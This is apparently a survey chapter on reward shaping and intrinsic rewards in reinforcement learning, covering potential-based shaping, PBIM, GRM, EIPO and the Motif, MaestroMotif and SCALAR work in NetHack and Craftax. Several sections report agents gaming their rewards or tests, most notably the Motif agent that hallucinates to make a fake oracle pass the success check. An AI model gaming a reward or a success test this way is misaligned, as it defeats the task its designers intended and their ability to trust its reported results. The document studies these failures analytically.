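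The reward function may also reward a step that is useful only because of what it leads to. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each approach. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent in a boat race that earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It circled through the same targets without ever finishing a lap. This error is easy to overlook because approaching the goal and hitting the targets were steps towards success, whereas a novelty bonus often has nothing to do with the task.

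### When a means becomes the end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go in a world with only three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

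The agent aims to earn the highest average reward per step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose only the reward at the instrumental goal changes, from −1 to M/20, which is 5. A full round now earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Under the original reward, it earns −1 per step, the worst average any policy can achieve.

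Marklund and colleagues describe this kind of error as a mixture of a state's reward and its value, which includes the rewards expected to follow it. In the example above, a mixture with just over 2% value is enough to make the agent stay. They prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst possible policy in this world if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They say an environment is vulnerable when the agent can't often visit the states with high reward but can often visit some states with high value and low reward. Many long tasks fit this description, because success ends the episode while the agent can repeat the steps that lead up to it.

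The mixture can arise unintentionally. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people choose the clip containing more reward. If they instead choose the clip that ends in a more promising position, the method treats how promising that position is as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip shows a single step and there is enough data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

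In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in Atari agents trained on learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed a ladder on the way to the key and stayed on the top rung, where the learned reward was high. This example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is probably too strict for real reward functions.

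Hierarchical agents reward the worker for reaching subgoals, which are by definition means to completing the task. The usual division of labour gives some protection against pursuing subgoals at the task's expense. A manager that learns only from the task reward gains nothing by repeatedly sending the worker to the same subgoal, such as a ladder. Adding the worker's subgoal reward to the manager's reward would remove this protection.

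### Rewards that cancel along a path

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to reward intermediate steps without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward to every move from s to s′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent earns reward for moving to a state with higher potential and pays it back when it leaves. Over three steps, the discounted total is

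$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain.

Suppose the floor has a potential of 0, the top of a ladder has a potential of 1, and γ is 0.99. Climbing the ladder earns an immediate reward of 0.99, each step spent at the top earns −0.01, and climbing down earns −1. An agent that goes up and straight back down earns 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. If it stays at the top forever, the discounted penalties add up to 0.99, which cancels the reward for climbing. The same cancellation would prevent the bicycle from gaining net reward by riding in circles.

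If the task continues indefinitely, the last term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Each action's value in a state s therefore changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). If two actions were worth 0.9 and 0.8 and the potential is 0.5, they are now worth 0.4 and 0.3. The same amount is subtracted from both, so the first action is still better.

Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function as the potential. If the shaping is exact and moves have predictable results, the task and shaping rewards add up to zero for every correct move and less than zero for every mistake, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Using the same function directly as the reward would fail badly in the three-state world, because the agent could keep collecting it from one place. A potential-based reward prevents this because it depends on changes in value.

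But someone who already knew the optimal value function wouldn't need to train an agent, and an approximation can work poorly if it enters the reward in some other form. According to Marklund and colleagues, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues studied rewards based on an action's "advantage", which is how much worse it is than the best action. The exact advantage preserved the optimal policies, but agents that learned from an approximation did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

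The original proof covers tasks that never end or that end in one fixed state. If an episode can end anywhere, the last term in the sum depends on where the agent finishes. An agent still at the top of the ladder when time runs out would keep its reward for climbing. In 2017, Marek Grześ solved this by setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode, which subtracts that reward wherever the agent stops.

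### Taking back an exploration bonus

A potential attached to each state can't reproduce most curiosity rewards, because the same state earns a different bonus on its first visit and its hundredth. RND's bonus depends on every screen the predictor has trained on. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the idea to bonuses like these with a method called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation, or PBIM. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, then loses all of them at once:

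$$F'_t = \begin{cases} F_t & \text{before the last step,} \\ -\displaystyle\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n & \text{on the last step,} \end{cases}$$

where N is the number of steps in the episode and the first step is step 0. The powers of γ make each deduction slightly larger than the original bonus, to make up for the delay.

Whatever the agent does, its total intrinsic return over the episode is zero. Partway through an episode, each future bonus will cancel with its own deduction, leaving only the deduction for past bonuses, which no future action can change. The best action under the combined reward is therefore also the best action for the task.

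*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* introduced Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back. The deductions for each bonus must together cancel it exactly, and none can come before the agent has received the bonus. Forbes and colleagues mostly used a fixed delay of D steps and made any remaining deductions on the last step. A delay of zero cancels every bonus immediately, while a delay longer than the episode gives PBIM. They also proved that GRM can reproduce every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies.

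For example, suppose an agent earns bonuses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in a four-step episode with γ = 0.99.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
| PBIM | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | −1.023 |
| GRM, delay of 1 step | 0.500 | −0.205 | −0.103 | −0.202 |

After discounting, the PBIM and GRM rows each add up to zero.

A bonus that is worth nothing in the long run can still help, because the agent needs time to learn about the deduction. Until then, it pursues the bonus and may come across the task reward while doing so. The benefit comes entirely during learning, so it is consistent with the guarantee, which describes an agent that has finished learning.

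Forbes and colleagues noticed that PBIM's deduction can also mislead the agent. Exploration bonuses are usually positive, so the deduction imposes a large penalty at the last step. The agent may learn to avoid places it reaches late in an episode, which are often the places it needs to reach in a task that requires exploration. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that the expected bonus at each step is about zero.

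The proofs require a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Counts, ICM and RND meet this condition, but Forbes and colleagues exclude most rewards based on empowerment. This exclusion seems too strict for exact empowerment, which depends on the actions available in a state, not the ones the agent later takes. It makes more sense for estimates that use the agent's actual later behaviour.

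### What an agent learns in a limited time

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in the 8×8 DoorKey puzzle with the count bonus described above. An episode ended after 640 steps if the agent hadn't reached the goal. The table shows the average episode length at the end of training, after 10 million steps.

| Intrinsic reward | β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 |
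| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 36.4 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, average not subtracted | 37.1 | 634.7 |
| GRM, delay of 10 steps | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 step | 36.9 | 37.5 |

*Steps per episode (lower is better).*

In the second setting, procrastinating often increases an agent's reward. The agent with the ordinary bonus took 62 steps to complete the task and needed 6.07 million training steps to settle on that policy. The GRM agents completed the task in about 38 steps, and the one with a 10-step delay settled on its policy after 1.19 million training steps. The agent with no bonus failed to learn the task.

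PBIM without the averaging step also failed, even though the same proof covers it. The puzzle's optimal policies hadn't changed, but the agent was far from learning one. Even with a delay of only one step, GRM took longer to settle on a policy in the first setting than an agent with no bonus. These figures are tentative, because the reported spread is between 16 parallel processes and doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

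In a small cliff-walking grid, where the agent didn't need a bonus, the corrections mainly kept the bonus from slowing learning. Ordinary Q-learning found the shortest route in about 500 episodes, and the versions of PBIM and GRM that subtracted the average did so about as quickly. With plain RND, the agent took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results in a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge. It tests PBIM, GRM and a third method, PIES, which gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training. All three preserve the optimal policies in theory, but none did better than plain RND, even though RND changes the objective and sometimes leads the agent to dance with skulls.

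The same paper proposes ADOPS, a method that changes a bonus only if it would alter the agent's choice. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 for the task and action B is worth 0.8, while their expected intrinsic returns are 0.05 and 0.30. The bonus would make B look better, by 1.10 to 0.95. ADOPS lowers B's intrinsic return to just under 0.15, so A stays ahead. B still has the larger intrinsic return, which PBIM and GRM wouldn't allow.

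Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS did better than plain RND on Montezuma's Revenge. However, the exact version of ADOPS needs the true optimal values, and in practice the agent uses its own estimates. Before the agent has found any task reward, it can't reliably use those estimates to identify the best action for the task.

Common training techniques can also interfere with the cancellation. For example, many systems divide rewards by a running measure of their size. If that measure doubles between a bonus and its deduction, the deduction cancels only half of the bonus. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) lists this kind of normalisation, stored experience and learned value estimates among the features of modern systems that affect whether the guarantees hold. Bahrpeyma also describes it as an unresolved question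 how quickly a reward can change without destabilising learning.

PBIM and GRM leave the optimal policies unchanged even when the task reward is wrong. If that reward ignores trampled plants, or already includes the value of climbing a ladder, both methods will preserve the mistake.

### Adjusting the weight during training

Chen and colleagues kept the bonus but changed its weight as the agent learned. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains one policy to maximize the task reward alone and another to maximize a mixture of task reward and bonus. The second policy is meant to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy would. That maximum is unknown, so EIPO uses the first policy's task reward in its place.

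The mixed policy's reward at each step is

$$(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{ext}} + r_{\text{int}},$$

where the intrinsic term already includes its starting weight. EIPO raises α when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the extrinsic one and lowers it when the mixed policy earns more. Suppose α is 1, the mixed policy scores 6 and the extrinsic policy scores 10. With a step size of 0.1, α rises by 0.4 to 1.4, so the weight on the task reward goes from 2 to 2.4. If the mixed policy had scored 12, α would have fallen to 0.8, giving the bonus more influence.

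EIPO collects data with one policy at a time, because running both throughout would take twice as much data. It uses that data to estimate how well the other policy would do, which works only if the two behave similarly. EIPO switches policies when its objective stops improving. Chen and colleagues found that switching after every update made performance worse, probably because neither policy had enough time to learn.

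Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND on 61 Atari games. The RND bonus helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge but badly hurt performance in James Bond, where the agent could find the rewards without it. In both games, EIPO matched the better of training with the bonus and training without it, and they report consistent gains across all 61 games. This is much broader evidence than there is for PBIM or GRM, which Forbes and colleagues tested mainly in small grids.

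EIPO isn't proven to keep the optimal policies the same. It compares the mixed policy with another learner, and both may be far from the best possible score. If neither has found any task reward, the difference between them is zero, so α doesn't change and how much the agent explores depends on the original weight. EIPO also needs a second policy and more computation, while PBIM and GRM only change the reward. EIPO seems more practical for a game like James Bond, but a proof matters more for tasks where any permanent distraction would be harmful, provided the agent trains long enough to benefit from it.

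### Three bonuses on five maps

Researchers usually judge a bonus by the agent's score, which can hide changes in the agent's behaviour. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues compared the behaviour of agents trained with and without a bonus on five MiniGrid maps. The bonuses were a count bonus, ICM and Max Entropy, which rewards unpredictable actions. They tested each bonus with and without GRM, and repeated every combination, including the agent with no bonus, ten times.

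To measure policy divergence, they ran each trained agent for 5,000 steps and counted how often it occupied each cell. They then added up the differences from the counts for the agent with no bonus and divided by 5,000:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left|S_{i,j} - S'_{i,j}\right|.$$

If one agent spends 3,000 steps in the left half of a two-cell map and 2,000 in the right, and another does the reverse, the divergence is (1,000 + 1,000)/5,000 = 0.4. Identical visit counts give a divergence of 0, and agents that never occupy the same cells give 2. The researchers averaged the divergence over ten layouts of each map. They left out the 16×16 DoorKey puzzle because most agents hadn't learned it.

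| Bonus | DoorKey 8×8 | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Max Entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

*Policy divergence from the agent with no bonus, before and after adding GRM.*

All three bonuses changed where the agents went. GRM reduced the divergence in only 5 of the 12 comparisons, although in theory it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But a high divergence isn't necessarily bad, because the agent with no bonus didn't always behave well. It failed to learn the 8×8 DoorKey puzzle in two of its ten runs, and in the empty room it often took the best route but sometimes took one with unnecessary turns. The agent with Max Entropy and GRM had a divergence of 0.78 in the empty room and followed the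 best route. The researchers don't report how much two agents without a bonus would differ from each other, so it is hard to say how much of the divergence came from the bonuses.

The effects on the score were just as mixed. In RedBlueDoors, where the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, the agent with the count bonus succeeded in all ten runs, the agent with no bonus in eight, and the agent with both the count bonus and GRM in seven. In the 16×16 DoorKey puzzle, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it. In FourRooms, every version except Max Entropy with GRM earned less on average than the agent with no bonus. Maps of where the agents went suggest that the bonuses kept them exploring inside rooms when they should have been looking for the goal.

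Some of these comparisons changed β as well as GRM, because Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned β separately for each version. For the count bonus, they used a β of 1 without GRM and 0.05 with it in FourRooms, and 1 and 0.1 in RedBlueDoors. GRM's apparent effect in those cases could therefore come partly from the smaller bonus.

The length of training also matters because the guarantee applies only once an agent has found an optimal policy. The paper gives the training length as 20.48 million frames in one place, 10 million in another and 2 million in a third. The listed settings (16 parallel environments, 128 frames per round and 1,000 rounds) come to 2.05 million frames, about a twentieth of the 40 million that Kayal and colleagues used. Such short training would explain why so few agents learned the large DoorKey puzzle. It is unclear whether GRM would have brought the policies closer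 together with more training.

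## Intrinsic rewards and skills specified by language models

A count bonus rewards all unfamiliar places equally, whether or not visiting them is likely to help with the task. A person would know from common sense that opening doors is usually more useful than bumping into walls. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, contain much of this knowledge. Researchers first used them to produce a single intrinsic reward, and later to specify whole sets of skills.

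### Motif: a reward fitted to preferences

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, worked with NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster and a new layout every time. A winning game usually takes a person between 10,000 and 100,000 turns. On 10 to 20% of screens, the game displays a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" In Motif, the language model never plays the game and only reads these messages. The method has four steps:

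1. An ordinary agent learns to maximize the game score. The researchers save about 10 million observations from different stages of its training and draw 500,000 pairs from them.
2. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads the two messages in each pair. It writes down what it knows about NetHack, analyses the messages, and chooses the better one or neither.
3. A second, much smaller network, the reward model, learns to give each message a number that fits these choices.
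4. A new agent plays the game and learns from the reward model's numbers, either alone or added to the task reward.

The third step uses a standard formula for the probability that message $a$ beats message $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

If "The door opens." has a reward of 2 and "It's solid stone." has a reward of 0, the reward model predicts that Llama 2 will choose the first message 88% of the time. When Llama 2 chooses neither, training pushes the two rewards closer together.

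Marklund and colleagues worried about this kind of learned reward. The messages with the highest rewards included ones about opening doors and finding hidden passages, which matter mainly because of what lies beyond them. Klissarov and colleagues see this as an advantage because the agent is rewarded for a useful step before that step brings any benefit, but such a reward could also lead an agent to open and close the same door forever.

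A final adjustment prevents this. The agent receives

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{r(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

if $r(m)$ is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. $N(m)$ is the number of times message $m$ has appeared in the current episode. A message worth 1 earns 1 the first time, 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third. However often it appears, the total never exceeds about 1.2. When the researchers removed the division by $N(m)^3$, the agent got stuck in endless loops, pursuing armour and weapons that it had no action for using.

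With this reward alone, the agent achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Training on the sum of the two rewards raised the score further. Random network distillation gave no significant improvement over training on the score alone. A version that gave every message the same reward wasn't competitive with Motif, so Llama 2's preferences made a difference.

The likely reason is that the score rewards an agent for going down the stairs, where it soon meets monsters it can't handle. The agent with only the intrinsic reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on the score killed its own pet in 99% of games, compared with about 33% for the agent with only the intrinsic reward, although the latter figure varied a lot between runs. Killing the pet earns points, and it stops the pet from taking kills that would have earned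 the agent more.

The intrinsic reward in these experiments depended partly on the task. The usual prompt told Llama 2 to "prefer agents that maximize the score in the game" and mentioned monsters, gold and stairs as examples. Without that sentence, the agent still played well, but its score was significantly lower. The comparison with random network distillation therefore partly measures the effect of including advice about the game in the bonus.

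Motif's advantage also depended on how hard the task was. In one set of tasks, the agent earned a reward only for reaching a particular dungeon level. When the target was the second level, Motif learned faster, but random network distillation ended with a higher success rate. When the target was the third or fourth level, agents with random network distillation or the task reward alone never succeeded, while Motif made significant progress.

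### The hallucinated oracle

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. The agent received a reward of 50 for standing next to her and nothing otherwise. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward added to the task reward, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time.

The researchers watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures, chosen at random. The agent then found another monster and stood beside it without attacking until it appeared on the screen as the oracle. The success check was based on what was displayed next to the agent,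 so it recorded a success.

Pressing Enter changes the monster's hallucinated appearance without using up a turn, so the agent could keep pressing it until the right one of hundreds of appearances came up, without giving the monster a chance to attack. If each change used up a turn, the wait should be slow and dangerous.

Klissarov and colleagues also trained an agent with a slightly different prompt. In it, they asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty and to choose the message more likely to show improvement, and they called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". With the resulting reward, the agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The success test was the same in both cases.

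This change in wording did not significantly change the game score, with or without the task reward. A designer who compared the two prompts on that task would have seen no sign that one of them would lead to hallucination in the other task.

### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues described what they saw as "misalignment by composition", in which rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour alone produce misaligned behaviour when an agent optimises them together. The behaviour of the agent trained on both rewards was clearly misaligned with the task, but it is less clear that both rewards were sound or that combining them caused the misalignment.

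The case for the intrinsic reward is fairly good. Agents trained on it alone played cautiously, in a way that looked more human. It also contains no term for the success test, so it gives the agent no reason to wait for a fake oracle.

The task reward is harder to defend. Klissarov and colleagues report that an agent trained on it alone didn't discover the trick, but that agent didn't find the real oracle either. It almost certainly couldn't survive long enough to do either, so its failure to discover the trick doesn't show that the reward is sound.

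Judging the task reward requires considering what a competent agent would do with it. Suppose an agent can fool the test in 30% of games and reach the real oracle in 15%. The task reward is the same for both, so it favours hallucination even if the intrinsic reward is zero. On this reading, the success test was faulty from the start, and the intrinsic reward only made the agent good enough to exploit it.

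The weights support this reading. Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 10 and the intrinsic reward by 0.1. Before discounting, a success earned 500, while a message one standard deviation above the average added 0.1 on its first appearance. Even a thousand different such messages would add only 100. The agent was pursuing the task reward as written, unlike the procrastinating agents in DoorKey, which neglected the task to collect a bonus. A correction that leaves the optimal policies unchanged, such as GRM, would have preserved the exploit.

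Rewards from the 70-billion-parameter language model led to success in the oracle task much more consistently than rewards from the 13-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions. If most of those successes came from hallucination, a better intrinsic reward made the exploit more common, as one would expect if the reward made the agent more competent.

A direct test would train an agent on Motif's reward until it can survive, then remove that reward and continue with the task reward alone. If the agent started to eat yellow molds, that would show the exploit requires competence but not a combined reward. If it looked for the real oracle, or learned nothing, the case that combining the rewards causes the exploit would be stronger. The published experiments don't include this test.

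They include a repaired version of the task, in which a success counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. The agent with both rewards still succeeded, though less often than before. This shows that it could learn the intended behaviour with the same intrinsic reward, so adding that reward to a task reward doesn't always cause misalignment. The result also suggests that the agent had learned to hallucinate because finding the real oracle was harder.

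The new rule excludes hallucinated successes by definition, so their absence doesn't show that the repaired test has no other exploits. The rule also doesn't help a designer who hasn't yet seen the problem. Klissarov and colleagues knew what to exclude because they had watched the agent play. Otherwise, a success rate of 30% would have looked like a breakthrough.

The oracle case therefore supports a weaker claim than the name suggests, which is that a fault in one reward can stay hidden until another reward makes the agent more capable. Testing each reward separately wouldn't have revealed the fault. This is still a serious problem for anyone who adds an intrinsic reward to make a difficult task learnable, because the success test has probably never been tried on an agent that could do the task. The case doesn't show that two sound rewards can combine into a bad one. The agents that delayed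 finishing DoorKey are a better example of that, because there was no mistake in either the count bonus or the task reward about what counted as success.

The reworded prompt also produced a competent agent, but that agent completed the task as intended. A faulty test and a competent agent were therefore not enough to guarantee the exploit. The details of the intrinsic reward affected which solution the agent found first. The comparison covered only two prompts, so it is unknown how often a sensible prompt would lead to hallucination.

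### MaestroMotif: one reward for each skill

A single reward can't easily describe a task with several stages, such as going down one branch of the dungeon, eating there, then coming back up and going down another. Many of the same researchers therefore extended the method to a hierarchy. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, chose five skills and described each in a sentence or two:

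- the Discoverer explores the current level, fights and collects items
- the Descender finds stairs and goes down
- the Ascender finds stairs and goes up
- the Merchant trades with shopkeepers
- the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed

Llama 3.1 turned each description into a reward by comparing pairs of observations, as in Motif. Besides the message, its input also included the dungeon level, the character's experience level and how both had changed over the previous 100 steps. Without this information about the character, performance fell to almost 30% of its full level. A larger version of Llama 3.1 wrote code that determined when each skill could start and when it should stop. It also wrote the manager, a short program that chose the next skill.

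The worker was one neural network that took the current skill's label as input and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from the five skill rewards. Training used no task reward, so there was no bonus coefficient to tune. For each new task, a person described what the agent should do and the language model wrote a new manager, with no further training of the skills. The language model could test the manager in a simple simulation and revise it up to three times.

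| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for the task | Task reward plus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi (the oracle's level) | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

*Success rates in reaching three places in NetHack.*

When Llama chose the actions itself, it reached the Gnomish Mines in 0.1% of games and never reached the other two places. MaestroMotif also completed three multi-stage tasks, with success rates of 25%, 7% and 8%. Llama acting alone, Motif and a third method for turning text into a reward all scored 0% on these tasks.

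The researchers gave MaestroMotif a lot of help. They knew which skills would matter in the early game, and for one of the long tasks they told the language model how the dungeon's branches were connected and which skill would find food. To test whether this information explained the results, they also gave it to Motif and to the language model acting alone, but neither improved much. This is good evidence that the division into skills was important, although people who knew the game came up with that division.

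The skills also had to be learned together. When the researchers trained each skill in separate episodes, most failed to maximize their own rewards. A Merchant that starts every game on the first level must learn to explore and survive before it meets a shopkeeper. When a manager switched between skills, the Discoverer and Descender could take the agent to a shop, where the Merchant could practise. The simpler skills therefore improved first, without anyone planning a curriculum.

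Klissarov and colleagues describe no exploit like the hallucinated oracle. One reason may be that the manager is a program written from a description, so it has no training process that could discover a trick for passing the success test. This also means it can't learn from its failures. The navigation task had also changed from standing next to the oracle to reaching her level, which is presumably harder to fake by hallucinating.

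The workers still optimise learned rewards, which they could exploit. MaestroMotif divides each reward by a count that covers only the last 20 steps, not the whole episode. A message that recurs every 25 steps could therefore earn its full reward each time, and the limit of 1.2 per episode no longer applies. The skill descriptions given to Llama include warnings against stealing from shops, in the Merchant's case, and against angering the character's god, in all five, but such warnings can only cover problems that somebody has thought of.

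### Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces: mixing the rewards

In MaestroMotif, the manager can activate only one skill at a time. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) lets the manager mix rewards instead. The researchers wrote five reward functions for NetHack by hand, without a language model, to reward the worker for revealing new parts of the map, going up a level, getting better armour, eating, and gaining experience.

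The manager chooses a weight for each reward and a duration between 1 and 128 steps. The worker receives the weights as an input and tries to maximize

$$r = \rho_1 R_1 + \rho_2 R_2 + \dots + \rho_5 R_5.$$

If the weights on exploration and eating are 1 and 0.5, and a stretch of play earns 3 for exploration and 2 for eating, the worker's reward is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Each of the five weights has three possible values, so the manager can choose from 3⁵ = 243 mixtures. Both levels learn at the same time, and the manager earns its own reward for revealing the map.

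Matthews and colleagues used map exploration as the task reward because the usual game score is easy to exploit. An agent can collect points indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. The map is finite, so an agent can keep earning the exploration reward only by moving to new areas. They report no cases of their own agent exploiting this reward.

They trained each agent for 40 billion steps and averaged the results over five runs. The hierarchical agent learned more slowly than the others at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps, and finished with the highest return. It was the only agent that regularly visited both of the dungeon's early branches, and it found the entrance to a third branch about twice as often as the next best agent. To reach that entrance, an agent has to go back up a level, which a flat agent trained only on map exploration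 rarely learned to do.

Adding more rewards generally improved the agent's performance, whereas an earlier method, whose manager could choose only one reward at a time, did worse with more rewards. This makes sense because a reward for eating is useful in a mixture but produces a poor policy by itself.

Matthews and colleagues concluded that hierarchy had improved exploration rather than long-term reasoning. In shorter runs of 8 billion steps, they varied the manager's discount factor from about 0.99 to 0.9995, and it had little effect. It should have mattered a lot if the manager helped mainly by planning further ahead, because a reward 500 steps away keeps 78% of its value with a discount factor of 0.9995 but less than 1% with 0.99. Even with a value close to 0.99, the hierarchical agent beat a flat agent that used 0.9995.

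That conclusion goes a little too far. The worker's discount factor stayed at 0.999 throughout, so it still gave weight to rewards hundreds of steps away. The experiment shows that the manager didn't need a longer horizon than the worker, which undermines one common argument for hierarchy, but it doesn't show that the agent could do without a long horizon at both levels. Flat agents did better as their discount factor rose to 0.9995, so long-term rewards mattered in this game.

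Matthews and colleagues also describe their method as automatic tuning of intrinsic rewards, since the manager can change the weights every few steps. They tested the flat agent with each of the four extra rewards alone and with all four together, but not with the 81 combinations of weights they had considered, because testing each one would have taken too long. A better fixed combination might have narrowed the gap.

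### SCALAR: correcting the language model's mistakes

MaestroMotif's skills depend on people describing them well, and its rewards stay the same once training begins. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had the language model propose the skills and then revise them based on the results. The experiments used Craftax, a survival game inspired by Crafter and NetHack, and its simpler version, Craftax-Classic.

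The language model reads the game's instructions and proposes skills. For each one, it specifies what the agent needs before starting, what the skill achieves and what it uses up. It also writes code for the skill's success test and reward. In one example, making a stone pickaxe earns a reward of 1, and each step towards the crafting table earns 0.01 times the distance covered. Moving away subtracts reward at the same rate, so the agent can't gain reward by walking back and forth.

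A planning algorithm then works out which skills must come first. To make a stone pickaxe, the agent has to gather wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe and gather stone. The agent carries out these earlier skills, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy for the new one. The earlier skills also continue to learn, and their returns include rewards from the skills that follow. A worker that collects iron but ends up badly injured beside an enemy is therefore penalized if the next skill fails. This addresses a common weakness of subgoal rewards, which don't reflect the state the worker leaves for the next skill.

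When a skill first succeeds, the language model compares what happened with its original specification and corrects the specification where they differ. Zabounidis and colleagues call this trajectory analysis. To collect a diamond, the original specification required 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron. The successful runs showed that 9, 5 and 1 were enough, so training restarted with the corrected numbers. The researchers also saved the game at the point where the earlier skills were complete, so the agent could practise the new skill without starting over each time.

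| Task | SCALAR | Without analysis or saved games | Best flat agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a diamond (Classic) | 88.2% | 67.3% | 46.9% |
| Eat a grown plant (Classic) | 91.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% |
| Enter the dungeon | 58.4% | 22.9% | 96.5% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Success rates after a billion frames, averaged over five runs.*

Removing only the saved games made almost no difference to the first three tasks, so the improvement there came from the analysis. In the plant task, the agent has to stay alive for about 600 steps while the plant grows. It needs to sleep, eat and drink during that time, which was clear from the successful runs but wasn't in the instructions. Saved games mattered more for reaching the Gnomish Mines, where the success rate fell from 9.1% to 1.3% without them.

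Zabounidis and colleagues also tested whether the agent could adapt to changes in the game's recipes. When a crafting table required more wood than the language model predicted, the success rate for collecting a diamond fell to 0.7%. With trajectory analysis, it recovered to 86.7%.

SCALAR did much worse than the flat agents at entering the dungeon. The flat agents earned rewards for every achievement in the game, including fighting, which helped them survive there. SCALAR trained only the skills its plan required, and an agent can enter the dungeon without having fought anything. This difference in rewards also makes the comparisons that favour SCALAR less fair, since the flat agents weren't rewarded for diamonds alone. SCALAR also had the advantages of written instructions, the ability to restore saved games, and a list of symbols describing the important facts about the world.

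The failures described in these experiments come from wrong quantities and missing preconditions, and trajectory analysis works well for both. It is less suited to a faulty success test, because it starts from runs that passed the test. If SCALAR had faced the original oracle task, the agent might have hallucinated in every run that passed. A language model that compared these runs with the intended skill might identify the problem, or it might list a yellow mold as a precondition for finding the oracle.

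## Intrinsic rewards in the training of language models

In Motif and its successors, a language model specified rewards for another agent. The language model can also be the agent that learns. Its state is then the prompt plus what it has written so far, and each action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The horizon is the length of the answer, which can be thousands of tokens. Researchers have used "skill" to mean several things here, including a numbered strategy for the whole answer, a note of advice in the prompt, and a pattern of activity inside the network that lasts for many steps.

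The extrinsic reward is usually 1 if a program confirms the final answer and 0 otherwise. It arrives only after the last token, but a pretrained model already solves some problems, so training can begin from those successes. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem and scores each one against the others:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

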